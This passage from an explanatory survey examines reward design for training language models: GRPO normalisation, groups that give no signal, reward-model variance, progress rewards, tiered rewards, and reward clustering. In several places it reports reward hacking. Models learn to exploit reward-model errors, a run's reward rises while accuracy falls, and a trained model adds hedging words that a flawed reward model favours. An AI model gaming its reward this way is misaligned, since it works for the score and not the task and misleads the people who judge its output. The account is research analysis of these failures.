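Muslimani and colleagues also developed a version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly, and used it to learn reward weights for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from comparisons that favoured faster laps. With the other weights fixed, this method raised the weight on progress along the track from the standard 1 to 7. The standard method of learning from comparisons lowered that weight to 0.5 because of comparisons that the reward couldn't fit. Average lap times were 270.7 seconds with a weight of 7, 276.0 with 1 and 277.7 with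 0.5.

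## How do reward scale and rarity affect the training of language models?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, especially for maths and programming. The model writes a complete answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer can be thousands of words long, so this reward is very sparse. But the model has already learned from huge amounts of text, so it often finds a correct answer within a few tries.

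### How GRPO compares answers

PPO needs a critic, which for a language model usually means training a second large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares answers with each other instead. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question. Answer i, with reward Rᵢ, has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one.

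Suppose one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 ≈ 2.65 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.38. If the correct answer gets 10 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation also become ten times larger, so the advantages stay the same. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages too. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every reward, therefore doesn't change the advantages.

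As with other normalised returns, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward. If a reward model, a network trained to score answers, gives seven answers 0.500 and the eighth 0.501, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0.

If the gap of 0.001 is only noise in the reward model, the language model gets a full-sized update towards an arbitrary answer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in a question's gradient under this normalisation. The bound is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the rewards, so it rises 100-fold if the rewards' variance falls to a hundredth and the noise stays the same. A right-or-wrong check avoids such tiny gaps, because with eight answers the standard deviation of the rewards is either 0 or at least 0.33.

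### Groups without a signal

A deviation of 0 means that all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, and the question contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the probability of a silent group is

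pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, about 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts (0.99⁸) contain no successes and so provide no training signal. The same share provides no signal at a success rate of 99 per cent, because all eight attempts succeed and there is no failure to compare them with.

| Success rate | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 16 | Silent groups of 64 |
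|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost none |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44 per cent of groups of 8 would be silent, and 17 per cent of groups of 64. The model failed every attempt on 4 per cent of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7 per cent, so the formula counts groups for these problems as silent at any size. This slightly overestimates the share of silent groups, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

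The share of groups of answers that provide no training signal can also grow during training. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the model got every answer right on more and more questions. Fewer questions then contributed to each update, which made the updates noisier.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 questions through five GRPO runs with groups of eight. Earlier work had labelled these questions unlearnable, but they did receive usable updates, so a lack of signal from silent groups can't be the whole reason the model failed to learn them.

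### Filtering, larger groups and easier questions

DAPO uses dynamic sampling to avoid groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. It keeps drawing questions and generating answers until the batch contains only groups with both. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. Four other changes raised this to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. That was the largest single gain, but they added the changes in only one order, so dynamic sampling might have contributed less without the other four.

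Dynamic sampling requires extra generation because it discards groups that provide no learning signal. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, it needed 3.5 times as many samples. *DAPO* argues that the delay may be small, since a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes, and reports reaching the same accuracy sooner. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it once accuracy had peaked at around step 75.

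Dropping the groups with zero gradients takes less compute than replacing them. This can increase the size of the update, because an average over the whole batch would otherwise count those groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that leaving them out raised the level at which performance plateaued, as did permanently removing questions once the model answered at least 90 per cent of attempts correctly.

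Filtering doesn't help the model with its hardest questions. At a success rate of 1 per cent, DAPO would discard 85 per cent of the groups of 16. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards questions of medium difficulty, and gives harder questions more attempts instead. Bay and Yearick calculated that a group needs 11 answers at a success rate of 50 per cent, and 69 at 5 per cent, to provide on average 95 per cent of the update that a very large group would. A single group size for all questions is therefore larger than necessary for some and too small for others.

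Groups that survive filtering still give biased estimates of the advantage. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a very large group would give a correct answer an advantage of about 9.9. But a surviving group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so the success rate appears to be at least 12.5 per cent, and the advantage is at most 2.65. For very easy questions, small groups overestimate the advantage of a correct answer instead. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it. To compensate, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard questions, which changes fewer than 30 lines of DAPO's code.

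Starting with easier questions avoids the problem if what the model learns carries over to harder ones. At a success rate of 30 per cent, only 6 per cent of groups of eight answers give no learning signal. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a small maths model trained only on grade-school problems nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests when the question format suited the model. With an unsuitable format, training on too narrow a set of questions led to worse results. The paper concludes that with the suitable format, training mostly reinforced reasoning the model could already do. Easy questions may therefore help less when a hard task requires new kinds of reasoning.

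### The dispute over dividing by the deviation

GRPO divides by a different σ for each question, so it changes the relative scale of the questions as well as removing the overall scale, which would be harmless by itself. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that a question's update is σ times the difference between the average gradient for its correct answers and the average gradient for its wrong answers. Without the division, the multiplier is σ².

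When one answer in eight is correct, it contributes 2.65/8 ≈ 0.33, and the seven wrong answers together contribute −7 × 0.38/8 ≈ −0.33. The multiplier is therefore 0.33, the same as σ. The table also includes a third option, dividing by the mean reward. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used this when training a model to multiply four-digit numbers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | No division | Division by the deviation | Division by the mean |
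|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Without division, a group with one correct answer has 44 per cent of the influence of an evenly split group. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 66 per cent, and dividing by the mean raises it to 175 per cent.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as GRPO does, changes what the model learns when gains on some questions come at the expense of others. With large groups and no division, training maximises the average of p, the success rate on each question. With the division, it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose one update would raise the success rate on a hard question from 5 to 15 per cent, and another would raise it on a medium question from 50 to 65 per cent. The second adds more to average accuracy, but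 the first adds more to GRPO's objective (0.34 against 0.30, before averaging over questions). If the model can learn to answer every question perfectly, both objectives lead to the same result.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this preference a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division. Wrong answers became much shorter in the paper's experiments. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length, a step that had reduced the penalty per word for long wrong answers. Removing that step is the more likely cause of the shorter answers, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of either change.

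Questions with random outcomes give a stronger reason not to divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model has to forecast an event that happens 80 per cent of the time, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Compared with a forecast of 80 per cent, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.12 more if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't, so the 80 per cent forecast scores higher on average. In a group of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages 1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap. The overconfident forecast then gets 1 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, so training favours it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division biases advantages in such tasks, while advantages computed without it stay proportional to the true advantage, and reports that GRPO makes models overconfident.

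*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a noisy reward model supplied the scores. Dropping it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. They prove, for a simplified policy, that when the variance of these rewards is low, the question's success rate curves less as a function of the parameters. A larger step is then safe, and dividing by a small deviation makes the step larger. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. The division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy was about 3 points higher with it on easy questions and about 7 points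 higher on hard ones, and part of the lead remained at step 500.

The division also helped a model with 7 billion parameters on a harder set of problems, though the test on new questions used only one run. On a set the model had already largely solved, three runs showed no clear difference. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety among the few questions that still gave a signal.

Dropping the division also makes the updates smaller overall. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage of a single success in eight shrinks nearly threefold. Comparing training with and without the division at the same learning rate may therefore partly measure the effect of step size. This could affect Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which the hardest quarter of the questions reached a success rate of 99 per cent with the division and 88 per cent without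 it. Step size is less likely to have affected Ge and colleagues' result, because they used a version of Adam, which cancels most of a uniform change in gradient size.

Two larger projects found that the choice hardly matters. *Magistral* (2025) compared dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, and not dividing at all, and found no significant difference in test results or answer length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* made a similar comparison and found the batch-wide standard deviation marginally better. Both adopted a shared divisor, which removes the effect of reward scale without favouring some questions in a batch over others.

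Recent open recipes agree more about removing silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, than about what to divide by. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default, with a right-or-wrong reward, division by the group's standard deviation, and dynamic sampling. The multiplication experiment of 2026 divides by the mean but also replaces silent groups with new questions. The disagreement about the divisor fits the evidence, since dividing by the standard deviation seems to help when rewards are reliable and questions vary widely in difficulty, and to hurt when scores are noisy or outcomes are random.

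### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

For tasks such as giving helpful advice, no program can check the answer, so developers use a reward model trained on people's preferences. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model good for training. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write. It might use most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish the language model never produces.

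Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's answers to a question, averaged over questions. If v is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise v a hundredfold, so they put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

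The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement as the true reward. Another reward model was built to rank all answers exactly as the true reward did but give them scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the reward models and the true reward, with accuracy measured on the language model's own answers.

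| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking with low variance | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but had low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model learned to exploit their errors. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average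 of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only six reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

The best reward model also depends on the language model, because different language models write different answers. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

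These runs used RLOO, a method that compares answers within a group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their scores. GRPO does divide by it, which would exactly cancel a uniform shrinking of a question's scores. But the division can't separate a small real difference from noise, so low variance can still be a problem. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the ranking of the scores. On a summarisation task, it reached GRPO's final reward on new questions after 100 steps, and its summaries at an earlier step won 52 per cent of comparisons with those of the final GRPO model. Ranking protects against extreme scores, but like the division, it gives a meaningless gap the same weight as a real one.

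### Rewards for intermediate steps

A single reward at the end doesn't identify which steps mattered. Process reward models score each step instead, but they bring back the risk that a model collects rewards for trivial steps without finishing the task.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid this by rewarding progress. Their agents carry out tasks on websites, where a success-or-failure reward may come only after many clicks. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each task into subgoals. To open the first item on a to-do list in GitLab, for example, the agent has to log in, find the list, review it and open the item. A network learns from past attempts to estimate progress P between 0 and 1, and each step earns an extra

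α(P(s′) − P(s))

where α is a fixed weight. Repeating a step earns nothing unless it brings the agent closer to the goal, and going back loses what the agent had gained.

This resembles potential shaping but lacks its full guarantee. The formula leaves out the discount factor and doesn't reset progress to 0 at the end, so an agent that fails after three of four subgoals can keep about 0.75α. Wang, Gooding and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee in return for easier learning. They use only the final outcome to train the network that estimates the chance of success.

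They tested the method on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. The open model Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, completed 6.4 per cent of the tasks without training and 30.9 per cent after learning from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 35 per cent without the progress rewards and 43.0 per cent with them.

The subgoals were useful but imperfect guides to success. About 79 per cent of attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded, but 40 per cent of successful attempts skipped at least one. The method also needs the stronger model to write and check subgoals, and it helps little if the agent can't reach the first one.

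After training, the agent got stuck midway in about 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 33 per cent after demonstrations alone. But it stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31 per cent. Wang, Gooding and colleagues saw this tendency in all their trained agents and attribute it partly to the final reward. Another language model judged success, and it often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not the details of its answer, so a wrong answer could still earn the reward.

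*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma's remedy is to make the reward depend on a correct final answer. This limits the reward a model can get from the other parts alone, but it also brings back some of the sparsity those parts were meant to reduce.

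## Do fewer distinct reward values help or hurt learning?

When all of a language model's answers to a question fail, a binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from, as happens in GRPO when every answer in a group gets the same reward. A graded reward, such as the share of ten tests that a program passes, would still give the closest answer the highest score. This is the main argument for giving a reward more values.

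The argument against is that many differences in score mean nothing, and a reward with fewer values can ignore them.

### How much information a reward can carry

A reward with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information per answer, so a binary reward carries at most 1 bit. It reaches this limit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the information is

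H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that a pass/fail reward carries 0.81 bits of information per answer when two answers in eight succeed, and 0.54 bits when one does. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it carries only 0.08 bits, because almost every answer fails.

If eight failed programs pass 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 8 tests, a binary reward gives them all the same score and carries 0 bits per program, while the share of tests passed carries 2 bits. But the formula also counts meaningless differences. If a reward model gives eight equally good answers eight different scores, the scores carry 3 bits per answer but no information about quality.

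### Making the best action stand out

Reward functions with the same number of distinct values can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compare reward functions by their action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. If the gap is small, a small error in the agent's value estimates can make it prefer the wrong action.

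One of their tests uses a 60-state chain, with the goal at the right end and γ = 0.95. Each of the three rewards below has two values and makes it optimal to keep moving right.

| Reward at the goal | Reward elsewhere | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

Q-learning did worse with the first reward than with the other two. The gap may not be the only reason, since a penalty on every step also steers the agent towards actions it hasn't tried. The gap also depends on scale. Multiplying the first reward by 20 would make its gap as large as the second's, so Sowerby and colleagues compare only rewards between −1 and 1.

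They also search for the best reward within these limits. The designer specifies the right action in every state, and a linear program finds the rewards that make it better than every alternative by the widest possible margin. The right action must also be the best at a lower discount factor, so that the agent needn't look as far ahead. On a small grid with lava, the search changed the rewards for a step, the goal and the lava from −0.04, 1 and −1 to about −0.02, 0.61 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was the right one 88,364 times on average with the new rewards, compared with 83,666 with the old ones.

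Sowerby and colleagues found that using more distinct reward values helped only when the values were well chosen. When they added a subgoal after every three states of the chain and gave each subgoal a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal worked significantly better than constant ones. When every state had its own reward, rewards with an action gap near 0 did much worse than those from the linear program.

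### Few values can need a very large range

The linear program needs detailed knowledge of the environment, which makes it impractical for most tasks. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, offer a simpler rule. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best and gives all states in a tier the same reward. With k tiers, the rewards must satisfy

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

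Staying forever in a tier with reward r gives a return of r/(1 − γ), so the rule makes one step in a lower tier worse than staying forever in the tier above. Zhou and colleagues prove that with three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), the optimal policy under this rule is Pareto-optimal for any transition probabilities. This means that no other policy can reach the goal sooner or more often without also hitting obstacles sooner or more often.

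Putting the rewards in the right order doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for the lava grid, all with lava lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5 per cent of them led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal.

The rule's drawback is that it requires a very wide range of rewards. At γ = 0.9, each tier must be more than ten times as negative as the one above it. If the best tier gets 0 and the next gets −1, five tiers could have rewards of 0, −1, −11, −111 and −1,111. The table shows the lowest reward for different numbers of tiers, calculated in the same way.

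| Tiers | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −11 | −101 |
| 5 | −15 | −1,111 | −1,010,101 |
| 9 | −255 | −11,111,111 | About −10¹⁴ |

A reward with only nine values can thus span a range of more than ten million. Dividing every reward by the largest penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the best tiers become almost indistinguishable. The five rewards at γ = 0.9, for example, become 0, −0.0009, −0.01, −0.1 and −1. Clipping the original rewards at −1 would be worse, because every tier except the best would get −1.

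Tiered Reward led to faster learning than a penalty of −1 per step, both for Q-learning on a grid with flags to collect and for PPO on three MiniGrid tasks. Part of this advantage probably comes from the tiers, since the agent gets information about its progress from them and not from the penalty. Tiered Reward also beat potential shaping based on the same tiers. That potential rewards the agent for staying within a tier, much as the corridor's potential rewarded standing still. Tiered Reward still kept its lead on the flag grid when all agents started with high value estimates.

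Adding tiers sped up Q-learning on four small environments. With PPO, more tiers helped on an empty grid, and seven or nine worked better than three or five on a task with a key and a door. But on a task with four rooms, performance fell with each increase beyond five tiers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the rescaling of rewards to between −1 and 0, and used a discount factor of γ = 0.5 in these experiments to limit the problem. With that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for a thousandth of its size.

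### When equally good answers get different scores

A reward model can give almost any number of different scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this apparent strength is a serious weakness. One of its examples is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The table shows scores from Skywork V1, a leading reward model.

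| Answer | Won in 2019? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Djokovic and Farah are equally correct, but their scores are 18 points apart, and Farah scores below Sock, who didn't win. If GRPO compared these seven answers, Cabal and Farah would both fall below the average score of −12.4, so training would make them less probable.

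Viswanathan and colleagues distinguish two properties of a reward model. Its discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance ε. Its specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. On the Wimbledon question, with ε = 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. Benchmarks mostly test discriminative ability, because they usually assume that one answer is better than the rest.

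They then show that even a reward model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can have low specificity. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and the average scores of the two groups are 1 apart. Each score also contains noise, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. For a tolerance between 0 and 1,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

With no tolerance, every good answer outscores every bad one, but two good answers almost never get exactly the same score. The average of the two measures is then 1/2. A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability, and the average becomes

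1/2 + ε − (3/4)ε²

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and the average is 5/6. Giving 1 to answers above a threshold halfway between the two groups, and 0 to answers below it, raises both measures to 1.

This result depends on putting the threshold in the right place. A threshold in the middle of the good answers would give different rewards to half of all pairs of good answers. The noise also never reverses the order of a good and a bad answer, which is unrealistic.

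Viswanathan and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with normally distributed noise and prove that the halfway threshold still gives a higher average than the raw scores, though the advantage can be small. If the groups are two standard deviations apart, their formulas give an average of 0.72 with the threshold and at most 0.68 without it. The threshold's discriminative ability is 0.71, compared with 0.92 for the raw scores with no tolerance. A designer who cares more about telling good answers from bad ones than about treating equal answers equally might prefer the raw scores.

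### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows where the thresholds should be, or how many there should be. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2 per cent of its units switched off. The spread of the scores gives an estimate of their uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers, the program calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ.
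3. It merges answers into clusters, as long as this probability stays above a chosen level for every pair in a cluster.
4. The clusters receive whole-number rewards in order of their average score.

This works with existing reward models and increases training time by about 15 per cent. The researchers used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ and the probability level for each reward model.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10. If the uncertainty in the Wimbledon scores is small, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh form one cluster, and the other four answers form another. The first three then get equal rewards, as they should. But Cabal and Farah get the same reward as the two wrong answers, because clustering can't correct an error this large.

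Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on a part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers. Each cell shows the percentages before and after clustering. The last column is the benchmark's standard score, which depends mainly on how often every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Standard score |
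|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 97 → 83 | 41 → 79 | 68 → 45 |
| ArmoRM | 93 → 85 | 35 → 56 | 49 → 44 |
| Skywork V1 | 99 → 97 | 42 → 53 | 80 → 70 |
| Skywork V2 | 98 → 96 | 45 → 50 | 71 → 57 |

The average of the two new measures rose for all four models, but the standard score fell for all four. Splitting the answers at the median score, which leaves only two values, raised specificity to about 60 per cent but lowered discriminative ability to about 67 per cent. The average of the two was lower than for the raw scores in every case. Reducing the number of values isn't enough, because the boundaries between values must also separate good answers from bad ones.

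### Does clustering improve training?

Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained reward models with a flaw. Most of the training comparisons favoured answers that followed the instructions, but 10 or 20 per cent favoured words such as "possibly" and "maybe" in equally correct answers. A language model trained on the raw scores first got better at the task, then got worse as it added more of these words. It answered one riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino", and later answers contained even more hedging.

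With clustered rewards, the model hedged less and kept its performance on the task. Clipping the most extreme scores also worked when 10 per cent of the comparisons favoured hedging, but it failed badly at 20 per cent. This setting suits clustering because the flaw was designed to have less influence than the real goal.

In a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four public reward models, using either a weak or a strong penalty for moving away from the original model. They tested the results on three sets of questions, giving 24 comparisons, each between three runs with raw rewards and three with clustered ones. Clustering improved 10 of the 24 by a margin they count as significant, and they report no regressions. The table shows average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the original model scored 47.2 per cent.

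| Reward model | Raw, weak penalty | Clustered, weak penalty | Raw, strong penalty | Clustered, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Viswanathan and colleagues' claim that clustering caused no regressions is too strong. With Skywork V2, clustering lowered the average under both penalties, by 18 points under the strong one. The standard deviation there was 28.3, which would fit two runs near 50 per cent and one near 1 per cent. In the failed run, the model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues don't count this as a regression because the ranges of the raw and clustered results overlap. But the failed run widened the clustered range, so a single very bad run can prevent this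 test from detecting a regression.

They point out that some runs with raw rewards failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the collapse. Three runs are too few to tell. The largest gains on MATH were also recoveries from poor training. With ArmoRM, clustering more than doubled accuracy under the strong penalty, but the model still scored lower than it had before training.

Another way to get fewer values is to build them into the reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues describe ordinal reward models, which Afsharrad and colleagues proposed in 2026. These learn from labels that record how much better one answer is than another, instead of only which is better. The result has the same structure as a clustered reward model but requires new labels and a new training run. Viswanathan and colleagues prefer clustering because it can be added to any neural reward model, but they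 didn't test the two against each other.

### Binary against graded rewards

The case for graded rewards is strongest when a model rarely succeeds. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths, with a binary reward and eight attempts per problem. In about 70 per cent of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. Verma recommends partial credit in such cases, but considers a binary reward adequate if the model already succeeds some of the time.

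But Verma also reports a case where a graded reward failed. A search agent's reward was F1, a measure of how many words its answer shared with the correct one. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Verma therefore considers partial credit safest when the score measures the goal itself, such as how closely a box drawn by the model covers the right object in an image.

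Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared a "hard" reward with a continuous one on grade-school maths. The hard reward gave 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for the right format. The continuous reward combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its text, signs of reasoning such as length and mathematical symbols, and consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Two hybrids moved gradually from one reward to the other.

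According to the abstract, hybrid rewards improved the speed and stability of training, but the hard reward gave the best accuracy, at 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the hybrids and 28 per cent for the continuous reward. The model quickly improved on the easier parts of the continuous reward without getting more answers right. With one run per reward and only 100 test problems, the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards could be due to chance. The experiment is also weak evidence about partial credit in general, because a long answer full of symbols isn't necessarily closer to being correct.

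*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the final reward. Average accuracy on five sets of questions was 48.2 per cent with an F1 reward and 48.0 with a binary reward for an exact match. Although the averages were close, F1 raised accuracy on factual questions, for example from 21.1 to 22.9 per cent on one set, and lowered it on grade-school maths and financial questions.

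The difference makes sense because F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Novak Djokovic", the nearly complete answer "Djokovic" gets an F1 score of 0.67. If the correct answer is "12.5 million dollars", the wrong answer "12.6 million dollars" gets the same score.

Noise can also cancel the benefit of an extra value. *R3S* (2026) rewards a translation of a maths problem if a model can solve it at least once. A three-valued alternative gave 1 if the model solved the translation almost as often as the English original, 0.5 if it succeeded less often, and 0 if it never succeeded. Final accuracy was 46.8 per cent with three values and 47.4 per cent with two, a small difference. The three-valued reward depends on a success rate estimated from a limited number of attempts, so chance can decide whether a translation gets 0.5 or 1.

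Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to whether differences in reward reflect real progress or noise. Partial credit helps when earning a higher score brings the model closer to full success, and it can hurt when the score reflects luck, style or superficial similarity.

### When accurate partial credit slows learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a model can get stuck on mediocre answers even when partial credit is accurate. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable preference, that preference grows in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The preference for a common, fairly good answer can therefore grow much faster than the preference for a rare, excellent one.

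Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The preference for the best answer grows at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82 ≈ 0.002, and the preference for the mediocre one at 0.1 × 1.62 ≈ 0.16, about 90 times as fast. The mediocre answer soon gets most of the probability, which raises the average reward. The best answer's reward is then only slightly above the average, and its probability is still tiny.

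If the mediocre answer also gets −1, only the best answer is above average, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. The proof assumes exact gradients, so even the rarest answer affects every update, but a real model learns only from answers it produces. The proof also assumes that answers don't influence each other. If they do, training on a mediocre answer can help when the best answer is similar.

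In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while a binary reward gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the binary reward. In other cases with one much easier instruction, it quickly learned both with partial credit but failed with the binary reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

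In this experiment, following both instructions earned the highest possible reward under either scheme, so the partial credit didn't change which behaviour was best. Partial credit needs more care in longer tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit for reaching intermediate points from a reference solution. A model that skips to a later point also gets full credit for the points it skipped. Without this rule, a model could earn more by visiting every point than by finding a shorter solution. The rule keeps the same optimal policies as a reward for the final answer alone, but Shang and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't guarantee faster learning.

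## Are sparse or few-valued reward functions easier to read?

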